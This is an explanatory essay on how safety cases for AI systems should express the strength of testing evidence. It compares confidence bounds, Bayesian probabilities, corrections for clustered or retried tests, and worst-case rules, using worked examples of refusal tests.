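# How safety cases should express the strength of testing evidence for AI systems

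## What a safety case claims, and what a single figure leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and regulators, outside reviewers and the organisation's own managers use it to decide whether the system may go into service. Writers on AI often borrow the wording of a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a body of evidence and a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", as quoted by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. This wording does not specify how the writer should convey the amount of evidence, and engineers, statisticians and philosophers disagree about how to do so.

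Safety cases first formally appeared in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Their best-known extension followed the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. The Cullen Inquiry's first recommendation, as Thompson and Taylor (2018) recall in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The resulting regulations date from 1992. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), operating an installation on the UK continental shelf would be unlawful after 30 November 1995 unless the Executive had accepted its case. Since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, high-risk residential buildings have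 needed something very similar, as Stroud (2026) notes in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*. Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems grew rapidly in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI versions because AI developers tend to argue at the moment of deployment, from the absence of bad test results, whereas an aircraft maker argues from decisions taken throughout design and development. If they are right, an AI case depends more on tests than an aircraft's does, and it matters more that readers can judge how strong those tests are.

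### Claims, evidence and the doubts about them

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) invented a fragment of a safety case that is small enough to examine in detail. Its top-level claim, the conclusion the whole case argues for, is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In the branch on new kinds of cyberattack, the developer claims that it would detect such an attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this one, covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and emergency shutdown.

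*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, in this example the record of a successful shutdown drill. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim.

That rule usually needs side-claims, which are stated conditions that must be true for a step of the argument to work. The drill supports the claim about shutdown only if drills resemble emergencies. The three stages fit into seven days only if each begins as soon as the previous one ends. If staff lose two days between stages, all three smaller claims can be true while the seven-day claim is false.

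A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step of the argument. In the fragment, evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure counts against the side-claim about drills. Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, as a record of a real shutdown that took ten days would. An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence, for example by pointing to gaps in the drill's log. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the inference drawn from it. For example, the drill may have gone well, but everyone knew the date in advance.

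In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) say that the developer must then either show on closer analysis that the defeater is mistaken or change the system or its case. Some defeaters remain after both, and these become residual doubts if the developer has assessed and accepted the risk they pose.

This layout makes the logic of a case easy to inspect, but it shows much less about the amount of evidence. In a diagram of the argument, a box that reads "all tests passed" looks the same whether it represents 60 tests or 6,000.

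### Sixty tests and six thousand

Suppose two AI systems should refuse any request for help breaking into a computer network. Testers send 60 such requests to system A and 6,000 to system B, and they count any reply with usable help as a failure. Neither system fails, so both have an observed failure rate of zero. That zero is a point estimate of the true failure rate, meaning a single best figure given without its uncertainty. The true failure rate is the probability that a system fails on one request picked at random from those it will receive.

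The two zeros provide very different amounts of evidence. If the testers drew their requests at random from real use and no result influenced another, a system that fails on 1 request in 100 would still pass all 60 of A's tests about 55% of the time, since 0.99^60 ≈ 0.55. Its chance of passing all 6,000 of B's tests is less than one in a trillion trillion. A better system, with 1 failure in 1,000 requests, would pass A's tests 94% of the time and B's about once in 400 attempts. A's result would therefore be unsurprising for a system that fails on 1 request in 100, while B's is strong evidence against a failure rate even a tenth as high. The observed failure rate, zero in both cases, doesn't show this difference.

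An observed failure rate leaves out how many tests were run, whether or not the rate is zero. If one system fails 1 test in 100 and another fails 100 in 10,000, both have an observed failure rate of 1%. But a system with a true failure rate of 3% would fail at most 1 test in 100 about one time in five, and would almost never fail as few as 100 in 10,000. One more failure would also nearly double the first system's observed rate but barely change the second's.

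| Test results | Observed failure rate | Rate if the next test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 60 | 0% | 1.6% |
| 0 failures in 6,000 | 0% | 0.017% |
| 1 failure in 100 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 100 failures in 10,000 | 1% | 1.01% |

One bad reply would double the estimate for the system with 100 tests and barely move the estimate for the system with 10,000.

### Beans, urns and the weight of evidence

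The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described this gap in the 1870s, using the example of drawing beans from a bag that holds two colours in an unknown proportion. Peden (2018) retells it with red and black beans in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*. One person draws 2 beans, another draws 1,000, and each finds that half are red. Both will guess that half the beans in the bag are red, but the second person has far better grounds. Peirce concluded that a proper statement of belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and another for the amount of knowledge behind it.

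In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) called the second quantity the weight of an argument. In his account, probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but either way it gives the conclusion "a more substantial basis".

In the testing example, new evidence can change both the probability and its weight. Suppose the testers of system A send 940 more requests and see 30 failures. The probability that A will refuse the next request falls to about 97%, but the estimate has more weight because it now rests on 1,000 tests. Weight can also grow while the probability stays the same. If the system with 1 failure in its first 100 tests fails 99 of the next 9,900, its estimated probability of failure stays at 1% but now rests on 10,000 tests.

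Keynes was cautious about how far weight could be measured. He thought the weights of two arguments could be compared with certainty only in limited cases, chiefly when both have the same conclusion and one has all the evidence of the other and more. By that rule, 6,000 tests of system B certainly outweigh the first 60 of them. Comparing them with the tests of system A also requires judging that the two sets of tests are alike in kind. A hundred times as many tests need not carry a hundred times the weight.

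Keynes also did not treat the spread of an estimate as a measure of weight, although the two usually go together. Suppose a quantity might be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. We know more than before, yet the remaining possibilities can be more scattered around the best estimate. He doubted, too, that weight had much practical use. More information is generally worth having before a decision, but at some point it stops being worth the trouble, and he found no clear principle for locating that point. A developer deciding when to stop testing an AI system faces the same difficulty.

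Later philosophers have questioned whether relevant evidence always adds weight. Peden, who agrees with Brian Weatherson, gives the example of an urn of 100 lottery tickets, 10 of them blue. The chance of drawing a blue ticket seems to be exactly 10%. If we then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where between 20% and 100% of the tickets are blue, we have more relevant evidence but a less precise estimate. Similarly, testers who learn that most real requests will come from a kind of user their tests barely covered know more about the system's use but can say less about its failure rate.

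### Three sources of doubt

Test results with no failures can be misleading because there were too few tests, because the tests were unlike real use, or because the argument around them is flawed. More testing of the same kind helps only with the problem of too few tests.

That shortage is the obvious problem with system A, because a fairly unsafe system would often produce 60 passes by luck. This doubt is also the easiest to quantify, as in the calculations above, provided the tests are a fair sample.

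System B has plenty of tests, but they may be unlike real use. Its 6,000 requests might be rewordings of 60 originals, or all in English, or sent only once each when an attacker would try a hundred times. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test oracle (the means by which testers judge whether an outcome is correct) that was checked extensively against the previous version of a system, whose requirements have since changed a little. They conclude that, with nothing more known about the oracle or the changes, this checking has no value as evidence that the oracle is sound for the new version, however much of it there was. Such mismatches are common with AI systems. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on models that a third party maintains and may update without notice, so last month's tests may have been run on a model that is no longer in use.

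No test set matches real use exactly. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are strictly untrue but true enough for the decision at hand. The claim that the tests represent real use is at best a felicitous falsehood, and the developer has to show that it is true enough. AISI makes a related demand of red teams, which developers engage to attack their own safety measures. A red team's failure to break a measure is evidence of safety only if the team was capable and had good reason to try.

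A safety case can also fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, even when every test is ample and realistic. Passing more tests doesn't fix this. The seven-day claim has this weakness, since drills could conclusively establish how long each stage takes without revealing anything about the pauses between stages. The same fragment explicitly considers only monetary harm, so even flawless support for it would leave other kinds of harm unaddressed.

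### Two meanings of "confidence"

The word people reach for when they report any of this is "confidence", and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

A statistician might report that system A's failure rate is below 4.9% at a confidence level of 95%. If A passes every test, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The 95% describes the procedure, which would give a correct limit in at least 95% of repeated studies. It is not the probability that A's failure rate is below 4.9%.

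In writing on safety cases, confidence in a claim is a degree of belief that the claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues follow Bloomfield and Rushby in holding that probability is the most natural way to put a number on that belief. Their example is a weather forecaster whose past forecasts of sunshine have been wrong 1 time in 20. The forecaster can say that tomorrow will be sunny and add "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The analogy is helpful, but it conflates a success rate with a degree of belief. The success rate of 19 in 20 describes the forecasting procedure, and it becomes a reasonable degree of belief about tomorrow only on the assumption, which they state, that the record is a guide to future forecasts.

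The confidence level can differ greatly from a reviewer's degree of belief. A reviewer who discovers that system A shares a model with a product that failed last month will believe the 4.9% limit less firmly, but the confidence level will still be 95%. The level also assumes that the side-claims are true. It accounts for the luck of a small sample but not for unrealistic tests or a faulty argument, so a reader who treats "95% confidence" as belief in the top-level claim overlooks two of the three sources of doubt.

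Degree of belief also differs from strength of evidence. As Barrett, Fox and colleagues observe, a claim may be highly probable after the tests because it was already so before them, in which case the tests may have added almost nothing.

### Six forms of report

Six forms of report are available to a developer who wants readers to see how much evidence stands behind a safety claim:

- An upper bound on the failure rate, at a stated confidence level, falls as clean tests accumulate.
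- A single probability of failure already includes an allowance for the doubt.
- A separate quantity for ignorance sits beside the support for a claim and the support against it.
- Graded words such as "low" or "high" express confidence, while a different set of words expresses likelihood.
- An assurance level grades how demanding the development, testing or examination of the system was, or must be.
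- An argument that leaves no credible doubt, the aim of Assurance 2.0, requires the developer to answer every known defeater or accept it openly as a residual doubt.

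## A bound on the failure rate with a confidence level

The standard statistical way to distinguish two results of zero failures is to report the number of tests, the number of failures, and an upper bound on the failure rate with its confidence level. System A's developer would write "0 failures in 60 tests, so a failure rate of at most 4.9% at 95% confidence". System B's developer would write "0 failures in 6,000 tests, so a failure rate of at most 0.05% at 95% confidence", a bound about a hundred times lower.

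This form has several advantages. The two counts are facts about the test, and any reader can recompute the bound from them, at a stricter confidence level if they prefer. Nobody has to state how safe they thought the system was before testing, which helps when a developer and a regulator would start from very different guesses. Developers who test less are also at a disadvantage, because fewer tests without a failure mean a higher bound.

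### From a clean result to a bound

A system that fails on a share p of requests gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 4.87% for 60 tests and 0.0499% for 6,000 tests. The confidence level is 95% because a clean result would have been less than 5% likely if A's true failure rate were higher than 4.87%.

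The shortcut 3/n comes from taking logarithms, which turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three and usually credit Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no complications does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Reliability engineers face the same problem with components that have never failed.

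When tests turn up failures, the bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. This is Clopper and Pearson's exact method, and statistical software can calculate the bound.

| Test results | Observed failure rate | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 failure in 60 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 0 failures in 6,000 | 0% | 0.05% |
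| 1 failure in 6,000 | 0.017% | 0.08% |
| 1 failure in 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 100 failures in 10,000 | 1% | 1.2% |

One failure in 6,000 raises system B's bound from 0.05% to about 0.08%, which is still about sixty times lower than the bound for system A, which had no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar result with a different method. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%, and testers send it 520 prompts. A test with no harmful replies favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A test with one harmful reply still favours it by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. The single failure does show that the model can produce the harmful reply, a possibility that no clean result can rule out.

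Reports also need to state whether the bound is one-sided. The figures above are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is the chance of setting the limit too low. A two-sided 95% interval splits that 5% between its two ends, and for 0 failures in 60 its upper end is 6.0%.

### Planning a test and fixing the threshold

Solving the formula for n shows that a developer needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean tests to claim a failure rate below p. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) lists the results for three thresholds: 29 clean tests for a failure rate below 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. Lowering the threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many tests, so this method cannot practically bound the rate of very rare harms.

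A plan that uses the minimum number of tests will often reject a good system. A system that fails on 1 request in 2,000 has half the failure rate allowed by a threshold of 1 in 1,000, yet it would pass 2,995 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 failure in 10,000, its chance rises to 74%. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a proposal for documenting how reliably a recipe for fine-tuning a model works, acknowledges the same weakness. With 59 training runs, a recipe that fails in one run in twenty is rated "established" only about four times in ten, although it fails less often than the stated tolerance. Developers can reduce this risk somewhat by planning for one failure, since about 4,740 tests with at most one failure also support a bound of 0.001.

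Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate, testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. A test set can therefore be large enough to support a claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time but much too small to support a claim that it is safer than the previous model.

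Srivastava builds the bound into Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED), a scheme for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. R-BED gives every important claim one of four statuses. For a claim about a rate, the evaluator must set the highest tolerable rate before the test. The claim is Supported only if the upper bound is at or below that threshold. If the bound is above it, the claim is Unresolved, which Srivastava stresses does not mean safe. A claim is Refuted if sound evidence shows a violation of a required condition, and Not applicable if there is a documented reason why it doesn't arise. Under R-BED, no one may deploy a system while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm is Unresolved.

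Suppose the developers of both systems had set a threshold of 0.1%. System B's claim would be Supported, and would still be Supported if the system had failed once. A second failure would raise the bound to 0.105% and make the claim Unresolved, even though the observed failure rate would be only 0.03%. System A's claim would be Unresolved even though the system had no failures in testing.

R-BED doesn't give a numerical rule for when a failure rate is bad enough to refute a claim. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, does. It classifies each promise to err at most 5% of the time as kept, broken or undetermined, and counts a promise as broken only when the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is above 5%. By the same rule, 12 or more failures in 6,000 would refute system B's claim of 0.1%, and 2 to 11 would leave it undetermined. This wide undetermined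 range seems right, because five failures in 6,000, for example, are compatible with a true rate on either side of 0.1%.

Srivastava also applies bounds to safeguards, using invented figures. In the example, 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without a control, and 1 of 80 does with it. From the raw rates, the control appears to cut harm by 96%. Srivastava instead divides the upper bound on the harm rate with the control by the lower bound on the rate without it. The ratio is 0.41, so the tests support a cut of only about 59%.

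Fixing the threshold in advance stops a developer from choosing one that the results happen to meet, but the threshold may still be a poor one. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked how often an evaluation procedure wrongly registers a signal. It found no errors across 20 components, which put the upper limit on the error rate at 13.9%. Because this was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, the verdict was "safety confirmed". The reasoning is sound, but a reader who saw only the verdict would be unlikely to guess that it was compatible with an error rate of one in eight. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions.

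### What spoils the count

All of this assumes that n counts independent tests. A developer can end up with an n that is too large or a failure count that is too small in several ways, some of them innocent.

The commonest is near-identical prompts. Testers often write a few dozen originals and then reword them, and a system that handles the original correctly will probably handle the rewordings too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction from the social sciences to language models. Write s_i for the score on question i, s̄ for the average score and SE for the ordinary standard error, the usual measure of how far an average may be off by chance. Then:

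SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster, such as two questions about one passage of text. If a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. Since error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, those 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. Miller advised reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now makes the adjustment automatically.

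The formula doesn't work when the tests find no failures, because every score then equals the average, both terms are zero, and the calculated error is zero too. Kaur instead applies the design effect, a correction that survey statisticians have long used. If each family of prompts has m members and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective number of tests is n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

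Suppose system B's 6,000 requests were 60 originals with 100 versions of each. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 550, and the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 0.5% instead of 0.05%. Kaur warns that this calculation is only a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family and gives a bound of about 0.2% here. With a correlation of 1, all the versions of an original pass or fail together, so there is no more evidence for B than for A. A test with no failures gives no information about the correlation, so the developer has to estimate it from other data or assume a cautious value.

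Sampling several responses to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response, which matters most to users, is therefore missing. Kaur also points out that a hundred probes from an expert attacker count as one trial if the attacker adjusts each probe based on the last.

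Retries distort the count of failures. If testers rerun each failed request once and keep the better result, a system that fails 3% of the time, independently on each attempt, will appear to fail 0.09% of the time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* rules this out by counting every run, including those a publisher would normally discard.

Stopping rules matter for the same reason. Stopping early in an unbroken series of passes does no harm, since the team reports a smaller n. But continuing after a failure until the results support the threshold makes a false claim more likely. Suppose a team plans 2,995 tests for a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and extends to 4,740 if it sees one failure. If the true rate is exactly at the threshold, this extra chance to pass raises the probability of wrongly claiming support from 5% to about 7.6%, and a second extension of the same kind raises it to about 9.4%. Restarting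 the count after each failure is much worse. A system that fails 5% of requests will eventually pass 60 in a row, after about 410 requests on average, and its developer could then report a bound of 4.9%. Some statistical designs allow for repeated looks at the data, but the developer must choose one before testing begins.

Finally, each reply has to be graded as a failure or not, and in large tests the grader is usually another language model. If the grader misses half of all failures, a test with no recorded failures limits only the rate of failures it would have caught, so the bound on the true rate doubles, from 0.05% to 0.1% for System B. The correction is easy if the developer knows the miss rate, but measuring that rate requires a sample of real failures graded by people, and the estimate has its own uncertainty.

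*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist attempts to get round their safeguards, met this difficulty. Its automated evaluator's error rate was above the target, and the paper explains that any margin of error it could report "would reflect sampling variation alone". It postpones detailed results for each system until they can be published with proper margins. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, found that the median improvement papers claimed was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, smaller than the measurement error on every benchmark it had checked.

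### What recent reports state

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the system cards of 2025 and 2026, the reports that developers publish with new models, give both sample sizes and intervals. The closest is Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, which found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests. No result came with the information on clustering needed to interpret it. The nine documents include the Claude 2 card from 2023, so the review is an imperfect measure of current practice, but it suggests that most readers of system cards cannot compute a bound for themselves.

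Counts from neighbouring fields vary a good deal:

| Reports examined | Share giving some measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, 2018–2024 | 16% used uncertainty estimates or tests to compare results |
| 28 reports of results in studies of AI hiring fairness | 25% |
| Papers that use a language model as judge | 45.8% |

The first figure is from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), as cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), and describes practice that mostly predates Miller's article. The second is from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), and the third is from *Ask Which, Not How Good*. None of the three figures covers developers' own safety reports.

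Two broader studies suggest that those are unlikely to be better. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers none. The study did not count how many results included confidence intervals. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical published safety evaluation as a "summary statistic only".

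*PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, reports its failures well. People rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, which the report gives as 3.61% with an exact 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. One way of instructing the models produced 6 failures in 72 cases, against 1 in 72 for the plain models. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and the report does not conclude that the instructions caused harm. It also breaks the failures down by model, which is useful because the pooled 3.61% isn't the failure rate of any one of them. Claude's 3 failures in 90 give an interval of 0.69% to 9.43%, much wider than the pooled interval.

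*ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work through a computer's command line, reports exact pass rates without confidence intervals or statistical tests. It says it omits them deliberately because the results are deterministic outcomes on a fixed set of tasks, and it advises readers not to make much of small gaps between models. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about those tasks. But a safety case needs to predict how an agent will do on the next task, and *ClawForge* doesn't show how far off its scores might be as predictions.

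### Which population the bound describes

The main objection to this approach is that the bound covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which requests were drawn for testing. As Kaur states formally, a clean result on requests drawn from one distribution gives a bound on the failure rate for that distribution but, without some further assumption, no bound on the rate in use. If system B's tests were all in English and it fails on every request in Welsh, the bound of 0.05% is correct for English requests but useless to a user writing in Welsh.

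Tests can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. As Kaur concedes, this evidence is weaker than it looks because the queries came from ordinary users, while tests of resistance to attack should resemble what attackers send. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

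Defenders of the bound reply that the report must name the population it tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An interval is hard to use unless readers know which kind of accuracy it covers.

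*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well models know Australian clinical policy, states specifically what its intervals cover. They treat the questions as draws from the set of precise, checkable rules that the benchmark's author would write, "not from clinical practice", and they leave out variation between repeated runs of the same model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 similarly discloses that the company built its main test of disallowed content from difficult cases, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test probably overstates the failure rate for ordinary users and may well understate it for a determined attacker.

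This reply answers the charge that the bound is misleading, but the reader must still decide whether the bound applies to real use. A developer can honestly claim "at most 0.05% on English requests written by our red team", but extending that to "at most 0.05% in use" requires a side-claim that the two populations are alike. Developers who know what real use looks like can sometimes narrow the gap by re-weighting their tests to match it. Otherwise, the safety case should present the bound as evidence about the tested population and state the side-claim next to it, so that reviewers can challenge it.

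The description should also include the version of the system. Srivastava ties each piece of evidence to a particular configuration of model, prompts, tools and permissions, and gives it a review date. Under R-BED's default rules, a major update to a model invalidates any evidence that critically depends on that model. A claim that rested on that evidence goes back to Unresolved, however many tests the old version had passed.

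## One probability that already includes the doubt

A bound with a confidence level gives the reader two numbers, and the developer can improve either by weakening the other. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) describes software that has handled 4,602 demands without a failure. Its developer can claim a failure rate below 0.001 with 99% confidence, below 0.0005 with 90% confidence, or below 0.00015 with 50% confidence. All three claims are correct, as are infinitely many others. The person who has to approve the system still needs to know how likely it is to cause harm.

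Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in, and give a single probability that already includes any doubt about the failure rate. Someone who thinks that failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely should put the chance of failure on the next demand at their average, about 1 in 2,000. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, uses the example of nuclear plant failure to derive from logical consistency that, without further information, the right probability for a single occurrence is the mean of the uncertain probability. Someone who knew that the rate was exactly 1 in 2,000 would face the same odds on that demand and should make the same decision. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, an article on risk analysis, adds that describing the uncertainty about a probability often has zero value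 of information, meaning that it would not lead to a better decision.

### One figure for each system

The simplest calculation starts from a uniform prior, a belief before testing that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem gives each rate p a new weight in proportion to (1 − p)^n, its chance of producing that result. The average rate under the new weights is the chance of failure on the next demand:

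∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

This comes to 1/62, or 1.6%, for system A and 1/6,002, or 0.017%, for system B. The probability already reflects the amount of testing, so readers can see that B has the better record without a second figure. If there are k failures, the formula becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The number also depends on the prior. A uniform prior puts the chance of failure at one half before any testing, which few people would believe of a finished product. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and it halves both figures, to 0.8% for A and 0.008% for B. More clean tests do not shrink this factor of two, because a result with no failures cannot outweigh the prior's assumption about how common very low rates are. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) warns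 that both priors add unjustified assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures.

A Bayesian figure can include doubts that a confidence level leaves out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the grader is broken and passes every reply. Under a uniform prior, 6,000 passes in a row would be very unlikely with a working grader but certain with a broken one, so B's clean result raises the probability of a broken grader from 1% to 98%. If the grader is broken, the tests are worthless and the chance of failure is still one half, so B's overall figure is about 49%. A's is about 20%, because 60 passes are weaker evidence of a broken grader.

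These figures are extreme because the uniform prior makes a good system so unlikely, but the effect also appears in a more careful model that Littlewood reports. For one set of starting beliefs in that model, over 17,000 clean tests lowered confidence in a claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. A developer in this position would gain more from testing the grader on known failures than from running another thousand tests.

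### How doubt raises the average

The fullest early argument for folding doubt into the figure came from Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*. They described an expert's belief about a failure rate with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The rate itself can then never be negative, and it has a long tail of high values. If the bell curve has centre μ and spread σ:

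most likely rate = exp(μ − σ²)

mean rate = exp(μ + σ²/2)

The mean exceeds the most likely rate by a factor of exp(1.5σ²), which depends only on the spread, σ. Bloomfield and colleagues held the most likely rate at 0.003 and widened the spread. The mean rose from 0.004 with a narrow spread to 0.01 with the widest, although the expert would still be about 67% sure that the true rate was below 0.01. The mean is ten times the most likely rate when σ is about 1.2, and a hundred times when σ is about 1.7.

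This happens because errors in the two directions have unequal effects. If the true rate is 0.03 instead of 0.003, the chance of failure rises by 0.027, while a true rate of 0.0003 lowers it by only 0.0027. The result doesn't depend on the distribution being log-normal. The paper repeats some of the calculations with a gamma distribution, finds little difference, and argues that any similarly lopsided distribution would have the same effect.

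In an experiment to test whether real beliefs are lopsided, 12 experts from several European countries judged a safety function in a published nuclear case study. They gave their judgements four times: after a 20-minute presentation, after each had received any extra information they asked for, after everyone had seen all of it, and after a group discussion. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the rate was below 0.01, yet the mean of their beliefs was about 0.01. The experiment was small, but it supports the lopsided shape of the distribution. It can't show whether the experts were right, because there was no known failure rate to check their answers against.

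If doubt raises the chance of failure, reducing doubt lowers it, even when nobody changes the system. British safety law already expects operators to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Bloomfield and colleagues wanted to add a second principle, ACARP, under which operators must also be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claimed risk is correct. Extra analysis and testing would count as reducing risk because they cut off the tail of high failure rates.

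The idea came from a 1998 report by a study group on computers in the nuclear industry. Regulators did not adopt it as a formal principle. But the industry's 2006 safety assessment principles do require independent "confidence-building", according to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

### The worst-case rule

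Few experts can describe a whole distribution of belief, and the regulators who licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station reasoned without one. The software in the station's main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. The regulators were not confident enough in that figure, but they accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review found that the backup system was better than previously thought. Littlewood recalls them reasoning informally that, because they had some confidence in the stronger claim, they could make only the weaker one and treat it as true. He asked what had happened to the remaining doubt. If a regulator is 90% confident in a claim, the reasoning must still account for the other 10%.

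Bloomfield and colleagues worked out where it could go at worst. Suppose an expert will say only that the failure rate is below y with probability 1 − x. Many distributions fit that statement. The most pessimistic one puts all the belief below y right at y and all the doubt at a rate of 1, where the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

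Suppose the target is a chance of failure of 0.001 and the expert has an argument that the rate is below 0.0001. If x is the expert's doubt about the argument, solving x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001 gives x ≈ 0.0009, so the expert must be about 99.91% confident. An expert who was 99% confident could claim a chance of failure no lower than about 0.0101, about a hundred times the rate in their argument. Both the doubt and the rate have to be smaller than the target. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence or that anyone would believe them if they did.

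The rule is harsh because it allows for a system that always fails. A handful of clean tests eliminates that possibility, as Bishop and colleagues went on to show. They recalculated the worst case for an expert who starts out 90% or 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.05%:

| Clean tests | Worst-case chance of failure, 90% sure at the start | Worst-case chance of failure, 99% sure at the start |
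|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 5 | 0.76% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

After 50 clean tests, the worst case shifts from a useless system to a mediocre one that could have passed by luck but still fails often enough to matter.

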